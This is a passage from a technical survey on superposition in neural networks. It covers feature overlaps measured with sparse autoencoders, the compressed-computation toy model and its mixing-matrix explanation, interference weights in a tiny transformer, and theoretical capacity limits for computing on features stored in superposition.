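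For the middle layers, researchers have to estimate the directions, usually with sparse autoencoders. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) compares two lists of estimated directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions. One list comes from Gemma Scope, a collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma models, and the other describes changes that fine-tuning made to the model. The researchers matched each of the 16,384 directions in the second list with the most similar direction in the first, and the overlap between matched directions averaged about 0.071.

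The paper compares this figure with an expected value of about 0 for random directions and concludes that the two lists are weakly aligned. That expected value is the average overlap of a single random pair, but the largest of many overlaps is well above zero even by chance. If the first list also has 16,384 entries, the median largest overlap for random directions would be about 0.066. The measured medians range from 0.0655 to 0.0671, so a typical fine-tuning direction is about as close to its nearest counterpart as a random direction would be. The average is higher than the median because a few directions have much closer counterparts. In each setting, fewer than 1% of directions had an overlap above 0.3, and at most 0.02% had one above 0.7.

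A second measurement in the paper does suggest some alignment. The researchers took the 256 main directions of each list and measured the angles between the two subspaces they span. The average angle was between 72 and 75 degrees, compared with about 77 degrees for two random subspaces of this size.

A feature's largest overlap depends on how many other features it is compared with. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a test set for sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The feature directions started out random, and a short optimisation then reduced their overlaps. Each feature's largest overlap still averages about 0.15, four times the typical overlap of 1/√768 ≈ 0.036. They estimate that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would have a similar average largest overlap.

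Measurements based on autoencoders also depend on the training run. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) matched directions between runs that differed only in their random initialization. Some directions had a close match in the other run, but for others the best match was relatively unrelated. The overlap between two directions from a single run may therefore partly reflect that run rather than the language model.

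The measurements so far are compatible with most overlaps between learned directions looking random and a minority being much larger. The typical overlap can stay near 1/√d even if related features form tight clusters, because nearly all pairs of features are unrelated. However, the clusters may matter most for interference, because their features are often active together.

### Features that are not single directions

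A single value along one direction doesn't capture some properties. Months are an example, because December is as close to January as to November. Engels and colleagues found that some concepts in language models span several dimensions, and Gurnee and colleagues found that some quantities vary along curved surfaces or lines. Shi and colleagues cite both findings but say they don't show how common such features are.

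A circle of months can arise in two ways. In the word-list model above, the months are twelve separate features, and their directions form a circle because of how often the months appear together. In other networks, the circle represents a single changing quantity, such as an angle, by storing its sine and cosine in two dimensions. Counting every point on such a circle as a separate feature would greatly overstate the amount of superposition.

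*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* tests the second case with a small network that predicts the relative position of two US cities, such as Seattle being north-west of Denver. Each pair of cities appears only once in the data, so correlations between cities can't explain how the network arranges them. Two linear readouts, fitted on some of the cities, recovered the map coordinates of the others, explaining 98% of the variance. Accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 93.2% when the researchers kept the directions for these coordinates and replaced the rest of the city vectors with averages, but it fell to 22.4% when they removed just the coordinate directions.

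Interference can cause more decoding errors for these features than for features that each have their own direction. Suppose a network stores the month as a point on a circle of radius 1 in a random plane, and 49 other features of size 1 are active in 1,000 dimensions. Each of the point's two coordinates has an error of about 0.22. Neighbouring months are only 0.52 apart on the circle, so a decoder that picks the nearest month would be wrong about a quarter of the time. If each month had its own random direction instead, the decoder would be wrong less than 1% of the time.

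A circle may still be useful for computation, since moving forward by any number of months is a rotation. Networks trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, also use circles. In one such network, keeping only the sine and cosine directions preserved 94% accuracy, and removing them reduced accuracy from 100% to 3%.

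## Embedding noise in weights and training targets

Later layers of a network use the stored features, so overlaps between feature directions can affect what those layers learn. In one small model from 2025, overlaps in a random embedding added errors to the training task. These errors gave the model's neurons an advantage that made them seem to compute more functions than their number should allow.

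### Fifty neurons for a hundred functions

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, built the model to test a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms. It has 100 features with values between −1 and 1, most of them zero on any one input. A fixed random embedding W stores them in 1,000 dimensions. A layer of 50 ReLU neurons reads the hidden vector h = Wf and adds its output to h (a residual connection). The transpose Wᵀ converts the sum into 100 outputs. Training adjusts only the neurons' weights and minimises the squared difference between each output and fᵢ + ReLU(fᵢ).

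The residual connection already supplies fᵢ, so the neurons seem to need to compute only the 100 ReLU functions. Each neuron can compute one of these exactly. The obvious solution therefore computes the ReLU for 50 features and ignores the other 50. When an ignored feature is active, its average squared error is 1/6, so the average over all 100 features is 1/12, or about 0.083.

The trained network did better than this baseline. That looked like computation in superposition, in which a layer computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. Braun and colleagues suspected that their model's solutions depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, so they used a separate term, "compressed computation".

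### How the overlaps enter the target

The mixing comes from the small overlaps between the embedding's random directions. Let A be the matrix with which the neurons read the hidden vector and B the matrix with which they write to it. Since WᵀW = I + E, where E is the overlap matrix, the output is

Wᵀ(Wf + B ReLU(AWf)) = f + Ef + WᵀB ReLU(AWf)

The desired output is f + ReLU(f). The neurons' contribution, which is the last term, should therefore equal

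ReLU(f) − Ef

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, write this target as ReLU(f) + Mf and call M = −E the mixing matrix. Because the 100 directions are linearly independent, A and B can be chosen to make AW and WᵀB any matrices of the right shape. The original model is therefore equivalent to a plain layer of 50 neurons that takes the features directly as input and is trained on ReLU(f) + Mf.

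The neurons thus also have to cancel the interference that the transpose leaves behind. The network's advantage depended on this extra task, even though it sounds harder than computing the ReLUs alone. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs. They also took a network trained with mixing and continued its training without it. The loss went straight back to the baseline's, so mixing does not merely help training find a solution that also works on the clean task.

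### Why a harder task gives a lower loss

The case where only one feature is active at a time shows why mixing helps. For positive values, the 50 neurons then act as a linear map from features to outputs with rank at most 50. Without mixing, this map must approximate the identity on 100 features. If each feature is set to 1 in turn, the squared errors add up to at least 100 − 50 = 50, by the same argument that limits linear readouts. The baseline reaches this minimum, so sharing neurons could not reduce the error further on such inputs.

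With mixing, the map has to imitate I + M, whose eigenvalues lie on both sides of 1. It can reproduce the 50 largest and miss the 50 smallest, which account for less than half of the total. The drawback is that for negative values the target is Mf alone. Neurons that respond only to positive values miss it completely, and this error grows with the square of the overlaps. For a symmetric random M whose entries have standard deviation σ, the average loss is roughly

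0.083 × (1 − 17σ + 300σ²)

This estimate is lowest at σ ≈ 0.028, where it is 24% below the baseline, but it ignores some limits on what ReLU neurons can do. For a random M that isn't symmetric, a similar calculation gives about half the reduction, at σ ≈ 0.02.

The experiments fit this account fairly well. Bhagat and colleagues trained networks with random mixing matrices and values of σ from 0 to 0.08. The loss fell as σ increased to about 0.03, then rose. The typical overlap in the original model, 0.032, is close to the best value. Braun and colleagues had chosen the original model's width because the trained network beat the baseline at that width, whereas smaller widths caused too much interference.

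The learned weights are also consistent with this, since the directions that the neurons read and write lie mostly in the space spanned by the top 50 eigenvectors of M. When Bhagat and colleagues multiplied the two weight matrices, the product preserved about 50 directions and strongly shrank the others.

Shi and colleagues point out that the curves come from single training runs without error bars. The baseline loss of 0.083 applies only to the clean target, and Bhagat and colleagues did not calculate one for the target with mixing. They built a network by hand from a factorisation of M, which beat the baseline for a range of mixing scales but did not match the trained network, so it only partly explains the learned solution.

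Their work does clear up the question about sparsity. When each feature was active less than about 5% of the time during training, the networks gave every feature a similar, weakened response. Networks trained with features active more than about 20% of the time used one neuron for each of half the features and barely responded to the rest. Braun and colleagues had tested each network only at the sparsity it was trained on, which hid the difference between the two solutions.

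### A loss that rewards sharing

In July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (a co-author of the two earlier papers) replied with *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They removed the residual connection, which sets M to zero, and made each feature active 2% of the time. With squared error, the network again learned half of the features and dropped the others. When they trained it to minimise the fourth power of the error instead, it learned all 100 about equally well. The standard deviation of the error across features fell from 100% of the mean to 3%. Every exponent they tried between 2.5 and 8 had a similar effect.

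The rank argument explains why the exponent matters. Reproducing 50 features exactly and dropping the other 50 gives a total squared error of 50. Reproducing all 100 at half strength can give the same total, with 25 from the weakened signals and 25 from interference. With fourth powers, the first solution's total is still 50, but the second's is about 6 because its interference consists of many small errors. If the interference is roughly Gaussian, the best strength is about 0.76 of the correct value, which makes the loss 37 times lower than the first solution's. The trained network's outputs had 0.81 of their correct strength, and its loss was 28 times lower than the first solution's.

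In the 2022 toy models, squared error was enough to produce sharing, and a ReLU after the readout could remove small interference. In this model the ReLU comes before a linear readout, so nothing removes the interference afterwards.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then found that each feature strongly activates a set of 5 to 7 neurons, called its codeword, and that each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The input weights are about 0.34 for neurons in a feature's codeword and −0.02 for the others. The output weights are close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights.

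To check that codewords identify features, they took the activation values that one feature produced and placed them on another feature's neurons. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, the second feature then had the largest output. They also rebuilt the network from the codewords and three numbers: one weight for neurons in the codeword, one for the others, and the scale of the output. Its loss was only 13% higher than the trained network's. Codewords designed by hand did equally well if they had small overlaps, but random codewords that weren't adjusted to reduce overlap had a loss 90% higher.

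Adding the random embedding back without the residual connection left the solution unchanged. The harm therefore came from including the embedding in the target, not from using it to store the inputs. But that test had ten dimensions per feature, so the features were not in superposition. When the researchers put them in superposition by reducing the embedding to 50 dimensions, the errors became less even, with a standard deviation of 20% of the mean. They did not check whether that network still used codewords.

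A separate group, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), reached the same conclusion about the loss in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*. They trained similar networks with 50 to 400 neurons and twice as many features as neurons. For each network, they calculated a limit on the number of active features below which a weighted sum with a threshold can detect any feature, whichever other features are active. The table compares trained networks with an untrained random code.

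| Neurons | Squared error | Fourth power | Untrained random code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| 400 | 1.1 | 10.5 | 8.9 |

Networks trained with squared error fail as soon as two features are active, because some of their features have almost no weight. Training with the fourth power of the error avoids this, but random weights also provide most of the resulting capacity. The trained network's advantage over random weights shrinks from 42% at 50 neurons to 18% at 400.

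The exchange shows that mixing caused the original advantage and that a network can learn a shared code without mixing. In this task, the loss function determines which solution training finds. Language models train on a different loss and have many layers, so we can't infer from this result how common shared codes are in them.

### Connections caused by overlap

In the compressed-computation model, the overlap matrix E creates unintended connections from every feature to every other feature's output. Researchers at Anthropic call these connections interference weights. They make it harder to understand a network by reading its weights, because they look like things the network has learned.

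Suppose that a layer should connect features according to an m-by-m matrix A, where Aᵢⱼ is the intended effect of feature j on feature i. The layer receives h instead of the feature values, so it needs a d-by-d matrix, and one simple choice is WAWᵀ. To find the effective connections between features, known as virtual weights, we multiply by the feature directions on both sides:

Wᵀ(WAWᵀ)W = (I + E)A(I + E) = A + EA + AE + EAE

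Only A is intended. The other three terms come from overlaps, and they can connect features that have nothing to do with each other.

The simplest case is a network that only passes each feature through a narrow layer, where the virtual weights are WᵀW = I + E. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, this matrix has 10,000 useful weights of 1 and almost 100 million interference weights. About 150,000 of the interference weights are larger than 0.1, so a useful connection of that strength would be hard to find by size alone.

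Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, considered two definitions of interference. Under the first, interference is the difference between a virtual weight and the ideal weight that the network would have without superposition. Under the second, a virtual weight is interference if removing it doesn't increase the loss. The definitions can disagree, for example when superposition makes a useful weight smaller than it should be. The missing part is interference by the first definition, but the weight is useful by the second.

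They tested these ideas in a model of the 2022 type with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained it twice from different random starting points and compared the two sets of virtual weights. The useful weights were clearly positive in both runs, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. Useful and interference weights also differed in size in this model. In a second model, where the features had to affect one another, the two kinds of weights overlapped in size, as they appear to in real language models.

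Both definitions take a lot of computation to apply, because the number of virtual weights grows with the square of the number of features, so ten million features would have 100 trillion virtual weights. Olah and colleagues therefore compared measures that are easier to compute, such as a weight's size, its average effect, and how often it has any effect. In results they describe as very preliminary, these measures looked more promising for finding the weights that matter most to the loss than for finding every useful weight.

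The formula above may also be too simple, because it assumes that a layer adds up separate weights for separate connections. Olah and colleagues doubt that this always holds. In their example, two features share one dimension but point in opposite directions, and a layer must double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both features, whereas adding a separate weight for each would give a weight of 4.

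### Interference weights in a small language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for these connections in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a hidden width of 256. They replaced its neurons with 4,096 more interpretable features using a transcoder, a small network that imitates a layer through sparse features. Writing out all the connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs produced 331 million virtual weights.

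For example, in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict a final "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" points to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Other paths through the network lower the score of "utions", so the model rarely gives it much probability. Similarly, the neurons in the compressed-computation model learned to cancel part of the interference from the residual connection. A weight that looks important on one path may therefore have little effect on the final output.

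To measure this, Turner and colleagues defined a weight's effectiveness as the size of its effect on the model's predictions, and its helpfulness as the rise in loss when they removed it. For a weight w from a source with activation s to an output token with predicted probability p, effectiveness is the average over the training text of

½ w² s² p(1 − p)

A large weight therefore has little effect if its target is always very unlikely when its source is active. Helpfulness is the average of

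ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw

where the last term counts only when the target is the correct next token. For "utions" after "IN", it never is. The logarithm is negative for a positive weight, so removing the weight can only improve the predictions. Its effectiveness was about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN".

The largest weights were sometimes helpful. Those from a feature for Chinese text, for example, pointed to parts of Chinese characters. But the largest weights from a feature for the ends of French words pointed to Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moved the Arabic-script weights down the list, though some harmful weights remained among the helpful ones. Across the whole model, the most effective weights were almost all helpful, while those with moderate effects were a mix of helpful and harmful.

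Most of the virtual weights were unnecessary. The loss started at about 3.4, and removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised it by only 0.01. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Keeping just 1%, about as many weights as the original model has parameters, made the model much worse.

In a random sample of 7,765 weights, about 48% were helpful on average and 13% had no effect. Among the weights that had an effect, 55% were helpful, which is not far from what random signs would give. But the combined effect of the helpful weights was about 13 times that of the harmful ones. The top 2.4% of weights accounted for 90% of the total benefit. In the full model, 2.4% would be about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of original parameters.

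Removing interference weights therefore doesn't make even this tiny model easy to read. Turner and colleagues suspect that describing the model with different features, such as languages or parts of speech instead of individual tokens, would make the remaining weights sparser.

The definition also doesn't establish that overlap causes every harmful weight. The model's loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have corrected some of these weights. Overlap is a likely cause in many cases, because 4,096 tokens have to share 256 dimensions, but the loss measurements alone can't distinguish its effects from those of insufficient training.

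## How noise grows when a network computes on stored features

The tiny language model had only one layer of neurons, so interference between its features never reached a second layer. In a deeper network, each layer computes on values that already contain errors and passes its results to the next, so computing with features takes much more space than storing them.

Computing on features adds more noise than storing them because of the weights. When a network just stores features, only the active ones cause interference. But the weights for a computation stay in the network even when the current input doesn't involve that computation. They multiply any noise that reaches them and add the result to neurons that other computations use.

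### Packing small circuits into a wide network

Apollo Research described a way to pack many small neural networks, or circuits, into one larger network that runs a few of them at a time. The original error calculation was wrong for networks with several layers, so we use the corrected version from 2025. The larger network has d neurons per layer and holds T circuits, each with q ReLU neurons per layer, where d is smaller than Tq. At most z circuits are active on any input, and all the neurons of an inactive circuit should be zero. If we count every circuit neuron in a layer as a feature, m = Tq and k = zq.

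Each wide layer consists of q groups of d/q neurons. The first group holds the first neuron of every circuit, the second group holds the second neuron, and so on. Each small neuron has S copies within its group. Neurons of the same circuit are often active together, so they never share a wide neuron. Two different circuits share at most one wide neuron per group.

To read a small neuron, we average its S copies. Let Uₜ be the d-by-q matrix that has a 1 wherever a wide neuron copies a neuron of circuit t. The average is then Uₜᵀ/S applied to the wide layer, which is the transpose readout with a change of scale. If Aₜ is the circuit's own weight matrix, the weights of the wide network are

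(1/S) Σₜ Uₜ Aₜ Uₜᵀ

From right to left, this reads each circuit from the previous layer, applies its weights, and writes the result to the circuit's copies in the current layer.

The corresponding neurons of two circuits share a copy with probability about S²q/d. If they do, each circuit's readout includes 1/S of the other's value. The mean squared overlap is therefore q/d for any S. With z active circuits, the interference on an absent small neuron has a mean square of zq/d, or k/d, the same as in storage.

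### Three sources of error

The *embedding overlap error* is this familiar interference, which comes from correct values in active circuits.

The *propagation error* consists of errors from the previous layer that pass through the circuits' weights. It can't occur in layer 1, because we can choose where to put the circuits' inputs and so make the first multiplication exact. Layer 1 therefore has only overlap error, but this leaves a small false value in many of the inactive circuits. In layer 2, the weights of those circuits process the false values and write the results to their copies, some of which belong to active circuits too. If the weights roughly preserve the size of their input, each of the T circuits contributes zq/d × q/d to the squared error of an active circuit. The total is

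T × (zq/d) × (q/d) = zTq²/d² = km/d²

The variance of this noise is m/d times that of the storage interference. With m = 10,000 features in d = 1,000 dimensions and 50 features active, the standard deviation rises from 0.22 to 0.71, while the active features have values of about 1.

The *ReLU activation error* occurs when noise wrongly switches a wide neuron on or off. It adds nothing important to the total because noise can switch a neuron only if it outweighs the correct signal, so the resulting error is no larger than noise the other two terms already include.

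Without some way to suppress noise, every further layer would multiply the error by √(m/d). In the running example that is about 3.2 per layer, or 300 over five layers. The construction prevents this by using the flat part of the ReLU. It requires circuits that ignore small inputs when inactive, so a wide neuron that no active circuit uses stays at zero and passes no noise on. Inactive circuits still pick up new overlap errors in each layer, but these don't accumulate. In active circuits they do, and the error in layer l is about

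√((l − 1)km) / d

This holds only if the copies also move to different, randomly chosen neurons in each layer. Otherwise, the noisiest inactive circuits, those that share neurons with active circuits, would pass their noise straight back to the same active circuits.

Any neuron that lets a signal through also lets noise through, so each circuit should use only a small part of the layer. Many neurons can still be active at once, since two active ReLUs can combine into a function with a flat stretch that blocks noise. In GPT-2, about 20% of the neurons in these layers are active at a time, far more than in this construction.

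### A limit that grows with the square of the width

For typical errors to stay below the signal, km must be well below d², so the number of circuits T must be well below d²/(zq²). If every circuit has to work on every input, the estimated limit is lower, at about

d²/(z²q²)

apart from logarithmic factors. The second factor of z is the price of more copies. A circuit that shares a neuron with each of the z active circuits reads up to z/S times their signal, so S has to be larger than z. But each wide neuron then serves mS/d small neurons, each of which passes on noise with a mean square of about k/d, so the noise on a single wide neuron has a variance of about

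mkS/d²

For storage alone, the limit is exp(d/(8zq))/q circuits, which is the earlier limit for reading almost every combination with k = zq. With d = 1,000, four neurons per circuit and one circuit active at a time, that is about 9 trillion circuits. The limit for computation is 62,500, before logarithms and constants reduce it further.

The quadratic limit can be understood by counting weights. The wide network has d² weights per layer and each circuit has q², so the circuits can't have more weights in total than the network that contains them. Apollo Research notes that information theory already suggests this, because the bits needed to describe many unrelated circuits must fit in the network's weights. A better construction might improve the constants and logarithmic factors, but probably not the quadratic scaling.

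### What the correction changed

In the original construction, each circuit had a random subspace of the residual stream, the vector to which all layers add their outputs. These subspaces overlap, so each circuit also reads some of what the others have written. Apollo Research called this read-in interference and found it was larger than the errors from sharing neurons. For a wide network with d dimensions and d neurons per layer, it was about √(zTq² ln d)/d, the same as the propagation error apart from the logarithm.

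The mistake was to assume that noise from one layer would stay small in later ones. A reader who checked the calculation agreed with the result for a single layer, but found that with this embedding the noise grows too much from layer to layer. An August 2025 notice acknowledges the error and says that the main conclusions barely change. The number of circuits still grows with the number of weights, but the embedding had to change so that inactive circuits could block noise.

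The correction also matters for experiments. A toy model with one layer of computation, such as the compressed-computation model, has no propagation error. In preliminary training runs, one-layer models confined each circuit to a few neurons only when their inputs contained noise imitating an earlier layer's errors.

### A test with rotations

A hand-coded network tests the corrected construction. It fits 557 circuits of four small neurons each into layers of 1,000 wide neurons, or 2.2 small neurons per wide neuron. Each small neuron has six copies, so each wide neuron serves about 13 circuits. Each circuit rotates a two-dimensional vector of length 1 by its own fixed angle in each of five layers.

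A plain rotation doesn't ignore small inputs, so each circuit also carries an indicator α, which is 1 if the circuit is active and 0 if it isn't. The rotation happens only when α is 1. In each layer, the indicator passes through

ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5)

which is 0 for α up to 0.25 and 1 from 0.75 upwards. Smaller errors in the indicator therefore disappear. Errors in the rotated vector of an active circuit remain, because any angle is a legitimate value.

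An error of length 1 is as bad as always guessing zero. The table shows for how many rotations the circuits' error was below 1.

| Active circuits | Average over circuits | Every circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |

The error formula was accurate while errors were small, but its predictions were far too low once errors grew. With one active circuit, it predicts a mean squared error of about 0.03 after the fifth rotation, but the measured error was at least 1. This is probably because noise pushed some indicators past 0.25, which switched on neurons that should have been silent. Those neurons let through more noise, which switched on still more neurons.

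The predictions held when Tq²/d² was below about 0.004. For circuits of four neurons in a width of 1,000, this allows at most 250 circuits, or one small neuron per wide neuron. So at this size, the formula is reliable only where superposition isn't needed. If the same cutoff applies at larger widths, a network with 10,000 neurons per layer could hold ten small neurons per wide one. The test confirms the calculation for small errors but gives little direct evidence for the quadratic limit.

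The rotation circuits were also a difficult case because they all process their indicators with the same weights, so interference from different circuits tends to add up instead of cancelling. The test network handles the average weights separately and balances them with small negative weights elsewhere.

Language models seem to store far more facts than they could fit as independent circuits of this kind. One explanation, still speculative, is that many facts don't need a separate circuit. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The capital of France is" both lead to "Paris", so a model could use the same neurons for both.

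### Error correction between layers

Extra layers could remove noise from the active circuits too, but only if the correct values come from a known, discrete set. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes such a scheme for features that are either on or off. Its networks imitate Boolean circuits, where every stage combines on/off values using simple operations like AND.

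For the ANDs, each neuron sums a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it is active only when at least two of its features are on. To check whether "French" and "question" are both on, we average the neurons connected to both. If every input feature has its own coordinate and k is fixed, the number of neurons needed to make all pairwise ANDs readable grows only like a power of ln m. Shi and colleagues point out that this is the eighth power. For m = 10,000 features, (log₂ m)⁸ is about a billion, so we can't conclude much from this result about networks of practical size.

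A logarithmic width for almost 50 million ANDs is consistent with the limit on circuits because "all pairwise ANDs" is one fixed task, and no weights have to record which pairs matter. Hänni and colleagues prove that even random weights make all the ANDs readable if the layer is wide enough, so finding an AND with a probe is no evidence that a network uses it. A network needs more resources when it has to select particular ANDs and compute with them further.

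The selected values contain errors, which could grow exponentially with depth. Hänni and colleagues therefore insert a correction layer after each layer of ANDs. It works in three steps:

1. It reads every feature with the transpose.
2. It adds each result, with random signs, to about √(d/k) randomly chosen neurons.
3. It rounds the total on each neuron to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2, using a staircase function built from several ReLUs.

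The rounding removes all noise smaller than 1/3. The neurons then hold whole numbers, but the new feature directions still overlap. Each feature shares about one of its √(d/k) neurons with the active features, so a readout that averages over the feature's neurons is off by about √(k/d). This error is no worse than the error in the original storage, so the next layer can use the result as its input.

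We can find the capacity from the noise on a single neuron. Each feature now has S = √(d/k) copies, so the variance mkS/d² becomes

m√k / d^(3/2)

For fixed k, the rounding works as long as m stays below about d^(3/2). Hänni and colleagues state a theorem that a network of width m^(2/3)k², up to logarithmic factors, can imitate a Boolean circuit with m values per stage. The network needs twice as many layers as the circuit has stages, and the number of stages can be any fixed power of m. This holds when at most k values are on at any stage and k is at most about d^(1/3), though the network may fail on a negligible fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues note that the proof is a sketch and its supporting material is a draft.

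In the running example, with five active features, the noise on each neuron would have a standard deviation of 0.84, far too much for rounding to remove. Reducing the noise to a third of the tolerance while keeping ten features per dimension would take about three million dimensions. The exponent 3/2 therefore applies to very wide networks, and this construction has no benefit at a width of 1,000.

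There is some evidence that language models correct errors. Hänni and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Heimersheim and Mendel in which small changes to GPT-2's activations hardly affected its output. They call this weak evidence, since a network could be insensitive to small changes for other reasons. Borobia and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim that reports evidence of error correction for specific features in large language models.

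### Exact values after every stage

Adler and Shavit reached a higher capacity of almost d² computed features in 2024. Their network applies thresholds after each stage, so the next stage starts from exact zeros and ones. If every readout is on the right side of its threshold, no error accumulates.

Their results cover particular families of tasks, including computing a given list of ANDs and permuting the features, with at most two active features per input. Shi and colleagues describe how the construction treats features differently depending on how many outputs they affect. Features that affect few outputs use separate channels for those outputs, although the channels overlap. Features that affect many outputs share a code on the input side. For m outputs, this takes a width of order √m ln m.

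The lower bound comes from a counting argument. There are m! ways to permute m features, and a network that can learn any of them needs different weights for each. Its weights must therefore hold at least log₂(m!) bits, which is about 118,000 for 10,000 features and grows like m ln m. If the number of layers and the precision of each weight are fixed, the weights hold a number of bits proportional to d², so m ln m can't exceed a multiple of d². The capacity lies between about d²/(ln d)² and d²/ln d. Borobia and colleagues list the remaining factor of ln d as an open gap.

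### Why the two capacities don't conflict

Borobia and colleagues attribute the difference between d^(3/2) and nearly d² to what each stage passes to the next. In Hänni and colleagues' construction, each stage passes on approximate values, which a linear readout has to recover with a small error. When m is much larger than d, the Welch bound implies that no linear readout can reduce every error below about 1/√d. A threshold can tolerate larger errors, because the values it passes on are exact as long as the total interference stays below a fixed margin.

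The number of copies per feature roughly suggests why this changes the exponent. If each feature has S copies, an absent feature that shares a single neuron with an active one reads as 1/S. Keeping every such error near 1/√d requires S to be about √d. The noise variance on each neuron, mkS/d², then limits m to about d^(3/2) for fixed k. If a threshold follows, an error of 1/4 does no harm, so a few copies can be enough and the limit rises towards d². Adler and Shavit's network has a different layout, so this is only an analogy for their result.

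The table lists the capacities with their conditions. It leaves out constants, and also logarithmic factors in the two middle rows.

| Task | Active at once | What the next stage receives | Capacity at width d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing features | k features | Nothing | exp(d/(8k)) features |
| Small circuits of q neurons | z circuits | Approximate values | d²/(z²q²) circuits |
| Boolean circuits (Hänni and colleagues) | k values at every stage | Approximate zeros and ones | d^(3/2)/k³ values per stage |
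| ANDs or permutations (Adler and Shavit) | 2 features | Exact zeros and ones | d²/(ln d)² to d²/ln d outputs |

The small circuits reach a quadratic limit even though their active values are only approximate. They need few copies because they tolerate fairly large errors in inactive circuits, where most of the noise starts. But errors in active circuits grow with depth, so this limit holds only for a moderate number of layers.

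Hänni and colleagues also estimate informally that a network can store and compute with about d² features, and suggest that the lists of features learned by sparse autoencoders should grow at the same rate. For d = 1,000, that would be about a million entries. Their theorem guarantees only d^(3/2) features, or about 32,000, before including the factor for k and the logarithms. Borobia and colleagues warn against using the length of such a list to infer how many features a network can compute with, because an autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the hidden vector.
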